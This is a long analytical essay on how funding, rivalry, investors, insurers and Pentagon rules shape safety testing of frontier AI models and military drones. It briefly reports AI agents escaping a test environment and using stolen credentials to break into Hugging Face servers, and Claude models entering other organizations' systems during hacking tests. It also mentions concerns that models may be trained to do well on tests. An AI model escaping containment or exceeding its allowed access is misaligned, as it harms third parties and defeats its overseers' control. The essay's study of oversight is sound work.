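Employees run most of these tests. Developers also invite outsiders to test their models, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, but usually decide how much access to give them and for how long. At OpenAI, a group of employees reviews the results and advises the executives, who decide whether to release the model. A board committee can overrule them.

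A model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the incidents, which happened in January. The company found it in August, then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

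A safety review at the public launch comes too late to prevent accidents like these. Anthropic also reviews models earlier, before its own staff start using them, but the hacking tests were part of the safety work.

### How long testers get

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times account in which eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models and that the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. A week of similar testing would probably have missed them.

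OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. That is a reasonable defense for some kinds of test. A computer can send a model 100,000 dangerous requests overnight, which would take people months. If the model refuses them all, its true failure rate is very unlikely to exceed 3 in 100,000, though even at that rate a service that received a million dangerous requests a day could answer 30 of them. But automation does much less to speed up trials with volunteers, or the search for abilities that nobody thought to test for.

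The shortest periods may not be typical either. METR had about three weeks to test o3, which OpenAI released a few days after the Financial Times article appeared, and METR called its findings preliminary. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. If they were, the test results still apply to the released model, but outsiders cannot check whether they were, and even a little extra training can change how a model behaves.

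No comparable account of testing time has appeared for models released in 2026. Developers publish long documents about test results but seldom state how many days each group of testers had, so outsiders cannot tell whether testing periods have grown or shrunk since 2025.

More testing time would not necessarily provide much more assurance. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research have saturated, meaning new models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. AI testers who ask for another month may have to spend it developing a new test, whereas aircraft testers usually know how they would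 use the time.

### Who owns and controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it created a company to attract investors, and Microsoft became the largest of them. The nonprofit's board kept legal control of the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid." Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board reinstated him within five days. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

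The dispute suggests that a board with the legal power to stop a release might not be able to use it if staff and investors oppose the board, although the dispute was not about any particular model's test results. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned the following year after disagreeing with its leaders over safety. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* presents the reported cuts in testing as support for Leike's complaint.

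Investors later used staged financing to change how OpenAI was organized. In March 2025, less than two weeks before the Financial Times article, OpenAI announced a $40 billion round led by the Japanese group SoftBank. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

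The restructuring left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft with about 27 percent. Employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only the company's mission, not its profits, when making safety decisions.

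In February 2026, OpenAI announced another $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell to AI developers, together promised $80 billion, so most of the money is not subject to a venture fund's deadline. A stock listing would let OpenAI's venture investors sell their shares, but the company has postponed it, probably until 2027, according to Barmann (2026) in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*.

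### Who owns and controls Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, sets out an unusual division of votes:

| Group | Voting power |
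|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Other employees | Votes on certain limited matters, through a special class of shares |
| Public shareholders | One vote per share |
| Strategic business partners | Mostly non-voting shares |

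Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they could back a delay that cost shareholders money. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. A few founders seem to have the most influence over whether Anthropic releases a model. This protects them from impatient investors, but it also means that outsiders have to trust them. Dyck and colleagues found that fraud was more common at startups whose founders controlled the board.

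According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and it brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It is in no danger of running out of cash between tests. But it has promised to buy about $800 billion of computing power over the coming years, which is almost 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. To meet those commitments, Anthropic has to keep growing very fast, and it needs new models that customers prefer to its rivals'.

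The Korea Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO as Nvidia scandal rattles AI stocks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on November 19 at a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion. A listing lets early investors sell, which should relieve any pressure from fund deadlines. It also makes false claims about safety riskier for the company, because shareholders can sue over them, as TuSimple's did. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing.

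### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A company under heavy pressure from investors might be expected to avoid such a delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the company's security against model theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse filters improve. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

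Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's training run very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research to pause, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits.

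Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI research became more automated, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These estimates measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive, so they leave out any gain in safety. Six weeks of better security could be worthwhile even if the next model arrived on schedule. But outsiders cannot see Anthropic's training schedule, and a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company was due for a gap between training runs anyway. The pause on general releases is easier to check because customers will notice when it ends, and Anthropic loses sales while it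 lasts.

The delay was also more than some readers had expected from the company's filing. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

Anthropic's broader record is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an argument between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin pointed out that Anthropic's latest safety policy had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed choices that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biology, a delay to its model Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Those costs are real, but the policy change removed the commitment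 that most resembled a binding condition on release.

In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, so the company is slowing down from a much higher speed.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low in its August risk report, up from "very low" in the previous one. METR staff reviewed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for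 confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. It is like calling a drone safe because its battery is too small for it to reach a town. A more capable model needs a new argument, and METR did not think Anthropic had a good one ready.

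The review was fairly light and based only on the unredacted risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. For a later study, Anthropic gave METR far more access but used its right to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. One of them, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that the models might already have crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds by July.

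*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to supervise it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Its October review was nonetheless blunt. The bigger weakness is that METR can only publish criticism, and only as long as Anthropic gives it access. The Pentagon's test director also cannot stop a weapon, but a law guarantees the office's access.

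### OpenAI's dismissed researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information," which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Chan reports that the company gave no further details.

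The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three fear that their colleagues will now be less willing to disagree openly.

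Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the investigation's findings. Neither side mentioned investors. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, especially when rivals or foreign governments might benefit. OpenAI had invited METR in, and METR published a detailed report on the break-in in August, so the company was not hiding the incident. But if employees come to think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, evaluators will learn less, even if the three did break the rules.

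### Developers inside listed companies

Google and Meta fund their AI work from their own profits, so neither needs another funding round or an exit. Outside shareholders cannot easily hurry them either, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes and Google's two founders control most of Alphabet's. If venture funding were the main cause of hasty releases, these two companies should be noticeably more careful than OpenAI and Anthropic.

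The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. This material covered 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Eight outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in each area.

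| Developer | Ownership at the time | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private, with venture and corporate investors | C+ |
| OpenAI | Private, with venture and corporate investors | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | C |
| xAI | Private, with venture investors | D |
| Z.ai | Private, with venture and state investors | D |
| Meta | Listed company | D |
| DeepSeek | Private, funded by a hedge fund | D |
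| Alibaba | Listed company | D− |

Developers with venture investors received both the best grades and some of the worst, so as a group they did no worse than the listed companies. The sample of eight developers, three of them Chinese and working under different rules, is too small and varied to support a more detailed conclusion. The grades are also a year old. Companies score higher on the index for publishing their plans and test results, so one that tests carefully but discloses little would score badly, whereas recall counts for medical devices are biased against companies that disclose more.

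In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation, explaining that the release was experimental. Meta took a different risk by letting anyone download its Llama models. A company can quickly change a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, so testing before release matters even more for downloadable models.

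### Rivalry as an alternative explanation

Suppose two developers finish similar models on the same day, and each can test for six weeks or one week. If both take six weeks, each earns $10 billion from its model. If only one rushes, testing for one week, it wins customers from the other and earns $12 billion, while the slower company earns $7 billion. If both rush, neither gains a lead, failures put off some customers, and each earns $8 billion. Each company earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, yet both earn less when both rush than when both take six weeks. The result is the same whether the owners are venture funds, public shareholders or a family.

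Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but gave the public very little access to it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Alphabet owned Google throughout this period, so competition from OpenAI is the most likely reason for the change.

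OpenAI spent less time on testing while its type of ownership stayed much the same. It was a private company backed by Microsoft and venture funds both when it spent six months testing GPT-4 and in April 2025. It had few close competitors in 2022, but by 2025 it was racing Google, Meta and xAI, and City AM attributes the shorter tests to this competition. A few days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Over the same period, OpenAI had also automated more of its tests, and its valuation had risen about tenfold, to $300 billion, so its investors were expecting far more of it.

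Amodei (2026) also blames commercial competition, and warned in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives." Anthropic responds by trying to get companies to compete on safety. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies soon take an interest in the practice. Such competition could lengthen tests, at least where employees and customers can see the difference. Despite their rivalry, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training after the break-ins of 2026, according to Cotra.

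The effects of rivalry and venture funding are hard to separate. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a race for both market share and investors' money. Venture funds paid for much of the early growth of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Without them, Google might have faced little competition and waited longer to release its chatbot. Venture funding can therefore shorten safety testing across the industry, even at companies that never received it. A comparison of venture-backed and listed developers would miss this effect because both groups would be hurrying.

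If fund deadlines are the main pressure, Anthropic should give its testers more time once its early investors can sell their shares after a listing. If rivalry matters more, the listing should change little, and testing time should depend on how close the nearest competitor is. Checking this would require knowing how long testers had with each model, which the companies rarely disclose.

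## What investors can demand before and after they invest

Investors can ask a company for test records that the public never sees, and they have the most leverage just before they invest. Some venture firms have promised to check how safely startups develop AI, and the NATO Innovation Fund has detailed rules for the military technology it backs. But these promises and rules seldom require a product to pass a test, and nobody appears to have checked whether the investors who adopt them fund safer companies. Insurers could provide an outside check, but many are excluding AI from their policies.

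### When an investor can act

| Stage | What an investor could ask for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Before investing | Full test logs, including failures and the number of trials | Rival investors who ask for less |
| Contract | The right to send in an independent reviewer, and a named safety official who can stop a release | Founders with several offers |
| Board seat | Failure rates at every meeting, straight from the safety official | Directors who cannot interpret them |
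| Next payment | A passed independent test | A company that may run out of cash while it waits |
| Stock listing | Test results in the prospectus | Military secrecy |

Before investing, a fund should look at the raw logs and call the customers itself, since Theranos fooled investors with doctored reports. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), a checklist from the University of Tennessee, suggests asking for a live, unscripted demonstration with inputs the investor supplies on the spot. That would expose a faked device but reveal little about rarer faults.

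Contracts can give investors more power than their shares alone. According to A&O Shearman's *Venture capital reshapes how defense innovation is funded and developed*, early investors in defense startups increasingly buy 20 to 30 percent of a company and also negotiate vetoes. They could use a veto to block the first delivery of a weapon until an independent reviewer has seen the test results. The company's safety official would also need protection, such as a rule that only the board can dismiss them, though directors who want an early launch could still overrule that official.

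Military secrecy makes it harder for investors to check a company's safety testing. A fund manager without a security clearance cannot read a classified test report, but the fund could hire a reviewer with clearance. It can also ask for the results of the company's own unclassified tests, which often come before the classified ones.

Investors are also short of time. PitchBook's *LP Co-Investments in US VC* (2026) reports a median gap of 1.3 years between an AI startup's funding rounds in early 2026, down from 1.6 years in 2024. A fund that wants a month to examine test logs may lose the deal to a faster investor.

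False claims about safety become riskier for a company once it goes public, because shareholders can sue over them. But the company can satisfy the law by describing a danger without publishing its test results, and it may go public years after it releases the product.

### Paying for a test result instead of a demonstration

Suppose an investor has promised a drone startup another $20 million in six months if it reaches a milestone. The founder's shares will be worth $30 million if the money arrives and nothing if it doesn't. When the drone loses its radio link, it should abort, but 5 percent of the time it keeps flying. The founder can spend the six months either rehearsing a sales demonstration or repairing this fault. The repair has a 70 percent chance of working, which would cut the failure rate to 0.1 percent.

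The milestone could be a successful demonstration for a possible customer, at a range where the radio link is reliable. Or it could be an independent test in which a laboratory that the investor picks cuts the link without warning on 60 flights, and the drone must abort every time.

| | Founder rehearses | Founder repairs the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the demonstration (assumed) | 90% | 60% |
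| **Founder's expected gain if the demonstration decides** | **$27 million** | **$18 million** |
| Chance of passing the independent test | 5% | 67% |
| **Founder's expected gain if the test decides** | **$1.4 million** | **$20.2 million** |

Most of the 67 percent comes from multiplying the 70 percent chance that the repair works by the 94 percent chance that a repaired drone passes. An unrepaired drone can also pass by chance, which adds about one percentage point. The founder does better by rehearsing if the payment depends on the demonstration, and by repairing the fault if it depends on the test.

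The founder would still prefer the demonstration, because rehearsing for it is worth $27 million and preparing for the test only $20.2 million. If a rival investor offers the same money for a demonstration, the investor who wants a test has to make up the difference, so that the founder's shares are worth about $40 million after a pass, a third more than before. An investor who is the only one to ask for a test therefore gets a worse deal. If all investors asked for similar tests, founders could not avoid them by choosing another investor. *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, similarly proposes that governments share guidelines for evaluating venture-backed defense companies.

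A founder could game the test by repeating it until the drone passes. An unrepaired drone has about a 38 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the contract should limit attempts and require the company to report them all. The founder could also submit a hand-built drone that differs from the ones customers will get, unless the laboratory picks one from the production line. Or the engineers could make the drone abort at the slightest interference, so that it passes every time but is useless in battle. To prevent this, the test should also require the drone to complete missions while someone jams the radio. Even a well-designed test draws attention away from whatever it leaves out, such as whether the drone can tell a tractor from a tank.

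The investor may also be unwilling to enforce the condition. If the drone fails its test and the startup has no other money, withholding the $20 million could wipe out the investor's earlier investment. The founder knows this and may expect the investor to give way. A contract could make the threat more believable by releasing only part of the money after a failed test, say $5 million for repairs and a second test, and holding back the rest until the drone passes.

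### What investors have promised

In November 2023, 35 investors, including Lux Capital and General Catalyst, signed voluntary AI commitments from Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit coalition of investors and technology executives, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) quotes their promise to "audit and test to ensure product safety." One signatory, Radical Ventures, worked with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research center, to develop a framework for judging AI startups' safety, and shared it with other investors. In security technology, Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* urges investors to keep monitoring companies after they invest, but its principles are also voluntary.

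More detailed guidance followed in December 2025. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes questions that venture firms can add to their usual checks. The questions vary with a startup's industry and stage, and help firms find hidden technical problems, weak governance and heavy dependence on one supplier's model.

The firms behind those questions also surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 73 percent thought companies with more responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially (Fehlinger, *Pioneering VC Survey*, 2026). But only 14 percent rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as good, and 27 percent thought their firm had enough expertise (ImpactAlpha, *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*). Fewer than half included responsible AI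 in their checks (UK Private Capital, *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture*, 2026).

The true figures are probably worse, because the organizers sent the survey to networks of investors already interested in responsible investment. The share of investors who ask for safety test results is probably smaller than the share who ask about responsible AI, since "responsible AI" also covers matters such as privacy.

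Pension funds and other limited partners could put pressure on the venture firms that manage their money. About half of the surveyed investors expected questions about responsible AI when they next raised a fund. But ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* reports that limited partners tend to rely on the venture managers' knowledge of AI and admit they can't evaluate those managers properly.

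No published study appears to compare companies backed by signatories with other companies. General Catalyst, for example, led a 2024 funding round for Helsing, whose HX-2 drone reportedly did much worse at the front than in trials. Outsiders don't know what General Catalyst asked about testing or what Helsing would have done without the pledge. A fair study would also have to consider that careful investors may have been more willing to sign.

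### The NATO Innovation Fund

The NATO Innovation Fund, backed by 24 NATO members, invests in startups whose technology has both civilian and military uses. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) bars investment in companies whose main activity is making or trading weapons that international law prohibits. The strategy lists cluster bombs, landmines and nuclear weapons among these, but does not bar autonomous weapons as such.

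The NATO Innovation Fund judges each company on its strategic fit, the importance of its technology, its leadership, the harm it might do and its compliance with NATO's principles of responsible use. One of those principles requires testing of military AI for safety, security and robustness throughout its life. The fund also examines how a company tests and verifies its technology, according to a summary of the fund's *Responsible investing in defence, security and resilience*. If the fund's head of sustainability has doubts about an investment, they consult its lawyers and investment committee, and two further committees join if the problem can't be solved. The fund then reviews responsible use every year.

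These are more serious checks than a general pledge, but the strategy sets no minimum test result and does not make payments depend on one. The NATO Innovation Fund's published data don't cover testing either. Its *Statement on principal adverse impacts of investment decisions on sustainability factors* (2026) covers 18 companies that returned data for 2025, and has no figures for failed tests, accidents or injuries. Seventeen of the companies gave usable figures on the number of women on their boards, and only one or two could report their carbon emissions.

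The NATO Innovation Fund was following European rules on sustainability reporting, which weren't designed to measure weapons safety, and its annual reviews may contain test results that it doesn't publish. One of its indicators that does bear on safety shows that about 44 percent of its companies had no policy to protect whistleblowers in 2024. The fund has no figure for 2025. Employees gave early warnings at Uber and Shield AI, and this gap would be easy to close. But a policy may not change much by itself. In its *Article 8 SFDR website sustainability-related disclosures* (2026), the fund acknowledges that a company may have a policy and not apply it. Most of the data also come from the companies themselves.

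The NATO Innovation Fund plans to last 15 years, according to its *The only fund built for the Alliance*, so a slow test program should be less of a problem for it than for a typical venture fund. But it also wants governments to adopt new military technology within one or two years instead of ten, with some upgrades every week. Soldiers would get useful equipment sooner, though testers would have to check each upgrade much faster.

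### Changing how fund managers are paid

Good intentions did not protect social goals at the startups Aguirre studied, even those funded by impact investors, who seek social benefits as well as profit. These investors assumed that a company would do more good as it sold more, so they saw no need to change the usual venture model. The investor who objected when Pantry Mate laid off its head of sustainability could not think of any conflict between social and financial goals among the companies in its fund.

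The investors who said in the survey that responsible companies make more money may be making the same mistake. Even if they are right on average, they could still have to choose between another month of tests and an earlier launch. A weapons investor might similarly assume that each extra drone sold protects more soldiers, which is true only if the drones work.

Aguirre's main remedy is to tie part of fund managers' pay to social results. One impact fund in the study already required its managers to give part of their profit share to charity if they missed their social targets. But the fund had not set clear targets at the start and did not plan to measure results until near its end. Aguirre recommends setting the targets in advance, having outsiders verify the results throughout the fund's life, and applying similar incentives to startup executives.

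If part of fund managers' profit share depended on safety, that part would have to be large enough to compete with the reward for speed. In a $100 million fund that triples its investors' money, the managers' share of the profit is $50 million. If a tenth of that depended on safety, they could lose $5 million. They would earn it back if rushing a product brought the fund an extra $25 million in profit, so a tenth may be too little. The target also matters, because paying managers for low accident counts would encourage companies to hide accidents. Companies would have less reason to hide them if managers were paid for completed independent tests instead.

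Aguirre argues that longer funds can add to the pressure. To earn 12 percent a year, a 15-year fund has to multiply its money by about 5.5, while a ten-year fund only has to triple it. Barrot's results suggest that patience can still help, particularly if investors accept a lower return.

Aguirre also suggests that funds buy smaller stakes in more companies. In one example, a fund that invests in 50 startups could triple its money if eight of them sold for $250 million each, even if none sold for $1 billion. This approach would reduce the pressure on each startup to become enormous, but it might also weaken supervision, since fraud is more common at companies with many investors.

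Other proposals include directors with a duty to defend the company's social goals and a founder's right to buy out investors at a preset return of 7 to 10 percent a year. A safety director would be useful at any weapons startup. The buyout right would help few young startups, because buying back a $20 million investment after five years at 10 percent would cost $32 million. Aguirre has not tested any of these remedies, and they were not designed for product safety.

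### Insurance as an outside check

An insurer that pays for accidents has a direct interest in preventing them. In the earlier example of a startup that did better by skipping its tests, a serious failure caused $2 billion of harm. Insurance against all of that harm would cost at least $400 million for the untested product, which had a 20 percent chance of failing, and at least $100 million for the tested one. If the law required the startup to buy this insurance, its owners would run the tests.

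Some insurers do cover AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the startup Armilla began offering policies, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay if an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such assessments mainly concern business software. Ordinary product liability insurance may also cover accidents involving autonomous vehicles, according to Jones Day (2026).

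But insurers are increasingly limiting their cover for AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general or product liability policies. The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to almost any use or development of AI. In July 2026, it was still unclear how many insurers would adopt the standard clauses, and some may charge more for the risk instead. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November.

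It is unclear whether the standard clauses apply to weapons. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the clauses define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses." A chatbot clearly fits this definition. When a drone's software labels a vehicle as a tank, the label isn't obviously content, but an insurer could argue that it is a response.

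Other rules also limit insurers' interest in weapons. Standard general liability policies exclude injuries caused by war, so an insurer has little reason to ask how a drone performs in combat. But an insurer that expected to pay for training accidents, such as fingers severed by Shield AI's V-BAT, might insist on a propeller guard. It would have little reason to inspect the drone, though, if the government contractor defense protected the company from such claims.

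Insurers also lack the data to set prices. Erin Kenneally, whose new company aims to supply that data, says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). An insurer that checks only for those controls may therefore miss most of the risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a market for AI insurance. Requiring companies to share test logs and accident reports with insurers would help insurers set prices and give them evidence that most investors never ask for.

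Insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. Anthropic warned in its listing documents that a catastrophe could exceed what the insurance industry can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion saves at most $1 billion by preventing a $100 billion disaster, so it has a reason to demand some testing, but far less than the danger would justify.

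## What military buyers and lawmakers can require

A military buyer can insist on test results more easily than an investor or insurer can, because a weapons startup has few other customers. Pentagon policy already requires realistic testing of every autonomous weapon, and senior officials must approve some of them twice. But the policy sets no minimum reliability, and the strictest testing law covers only the largest programs. Since 2025 the Pentagon has shrunk its independent testing office and told its buyers to move faster. AI developers face lighter duties under laws in California, New York and Illinois.

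### From prototype to production

A startup's first Pentagon deal is often an "other transaction" agreement. Congress exempted these agreements from most procurement rules to attract companies unwilling to follow those rules. For a prototype, normally either a company new to defense work must play a significant part or the contractor must pay a third of the cost. If the buyer held a competition for the prototype and the project succeeds, the buyer can order production from the same company without another competition.

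A lot therefore depends on the measures of success that the buyer and the company negotiate. A careful buyer could include a limit of, say, two failures in 200 flights, but the law does not require this.

| Step | Evidence of safety required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreement | Whatever the buyer writes into the agreement | The office buying the prototype |
| Formal development | Test plans and a design that limits failures | Senior officials for most autonomous weapons, program managers for others |
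| Exercises and experiments | Local safety rules | Unit and range commanders |
| Volume production | Operational test results for the largest programs, contract terms for the rest | Pentagon or service officials, depending on the program's size |
| Fielding | Realistic tests and a legal review | Senior officials for most autonomous weapons, the military service for others |
| Major software change | New tests, and sometimes a new senior review | The same officials as for fielding |

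Safeguards are weakest before volume production. By law, a major program cannot go beyond a low rate of production until operational testing is complete, but a program generally counts as major only if it will cost billions of dollars. A $50 million order for small drones is exempt unless the Pentagon's test director chooses to oversee it. Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and before fielding, but not before the military orders thousands of them. If they find a serious fault at the review before fielding, the drones may already be in a warehouse, as the Army's headsets were.

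### Scarce production contracts

The Defense Innovation Unit made 450 prototype awards from 2016 to 2023, according to GAO. Only 62, or 14 percent, led to production. The unit reported a success rate of 51 percent because it counted only completed prototypes. That would mean companies had completed about 120 prototypes, and the rest were still under way or had ended early.

The 14 percent figure is too low, because the unit made 171 of the 450 awards in the last two years and many of those projects had not had time to finish. The 51 percent figure omits abandoned projects, so it is too high for a startup to rely on when deciding whether to apply. Most applicants never get a prototype award. Edwards (2024) reports that in fiscal 2023 the unit received 1,768 proposals, made 90 prototype awards and moved ten products into military use.

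Nobody can calculate the equivalent rate for the whole Pentagon. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) notes that these agreements are flexible but give the government less oversight of a contractor's costs. In fiscal 2024, the Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototypes and $2 billion to production under these agreements. Ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined planned to switch to ordinary contracts, but the Pentagon does not track how many prototypes led to production that way. Without those records, researchers cannot check whether the prototypes that won production orders turned out to be reliable.

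When contracts are scarce, a startup could still win one with a good demonstration rather than a reliable product if the buyer watches only briefly. For example, a buyer who sees only a few flights could choose a drone that completes 90 percent of its flights over a rival's that completes 98 percent.

| Chance of completing every flight | 5 flights | 50 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that is 98 percent reliable | 90% | 36% |
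| Drone that is 90 percent reliable | 59% | 0.5% |

A buyer who watches two drones make five flights each will often see no failures, and will then choose by range, speed or price. The startup that spent a year on reliability gains little from that work. Over 50 flights each, its drone would fail once on average and its rival's five times, a difference the buyer would probably notice. A startup that expects a short demonstration and has perhaps one chance in seven of a production order has good reason to spend its money on what the buyer will see.

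No study has measured how often this happens. The Navy's at-sea evaluation of Saronic's boat shows a buyer can ask for more. A cheaper remedy is to ask every competitor for logs of all its earlier flights, including failures.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. Its latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

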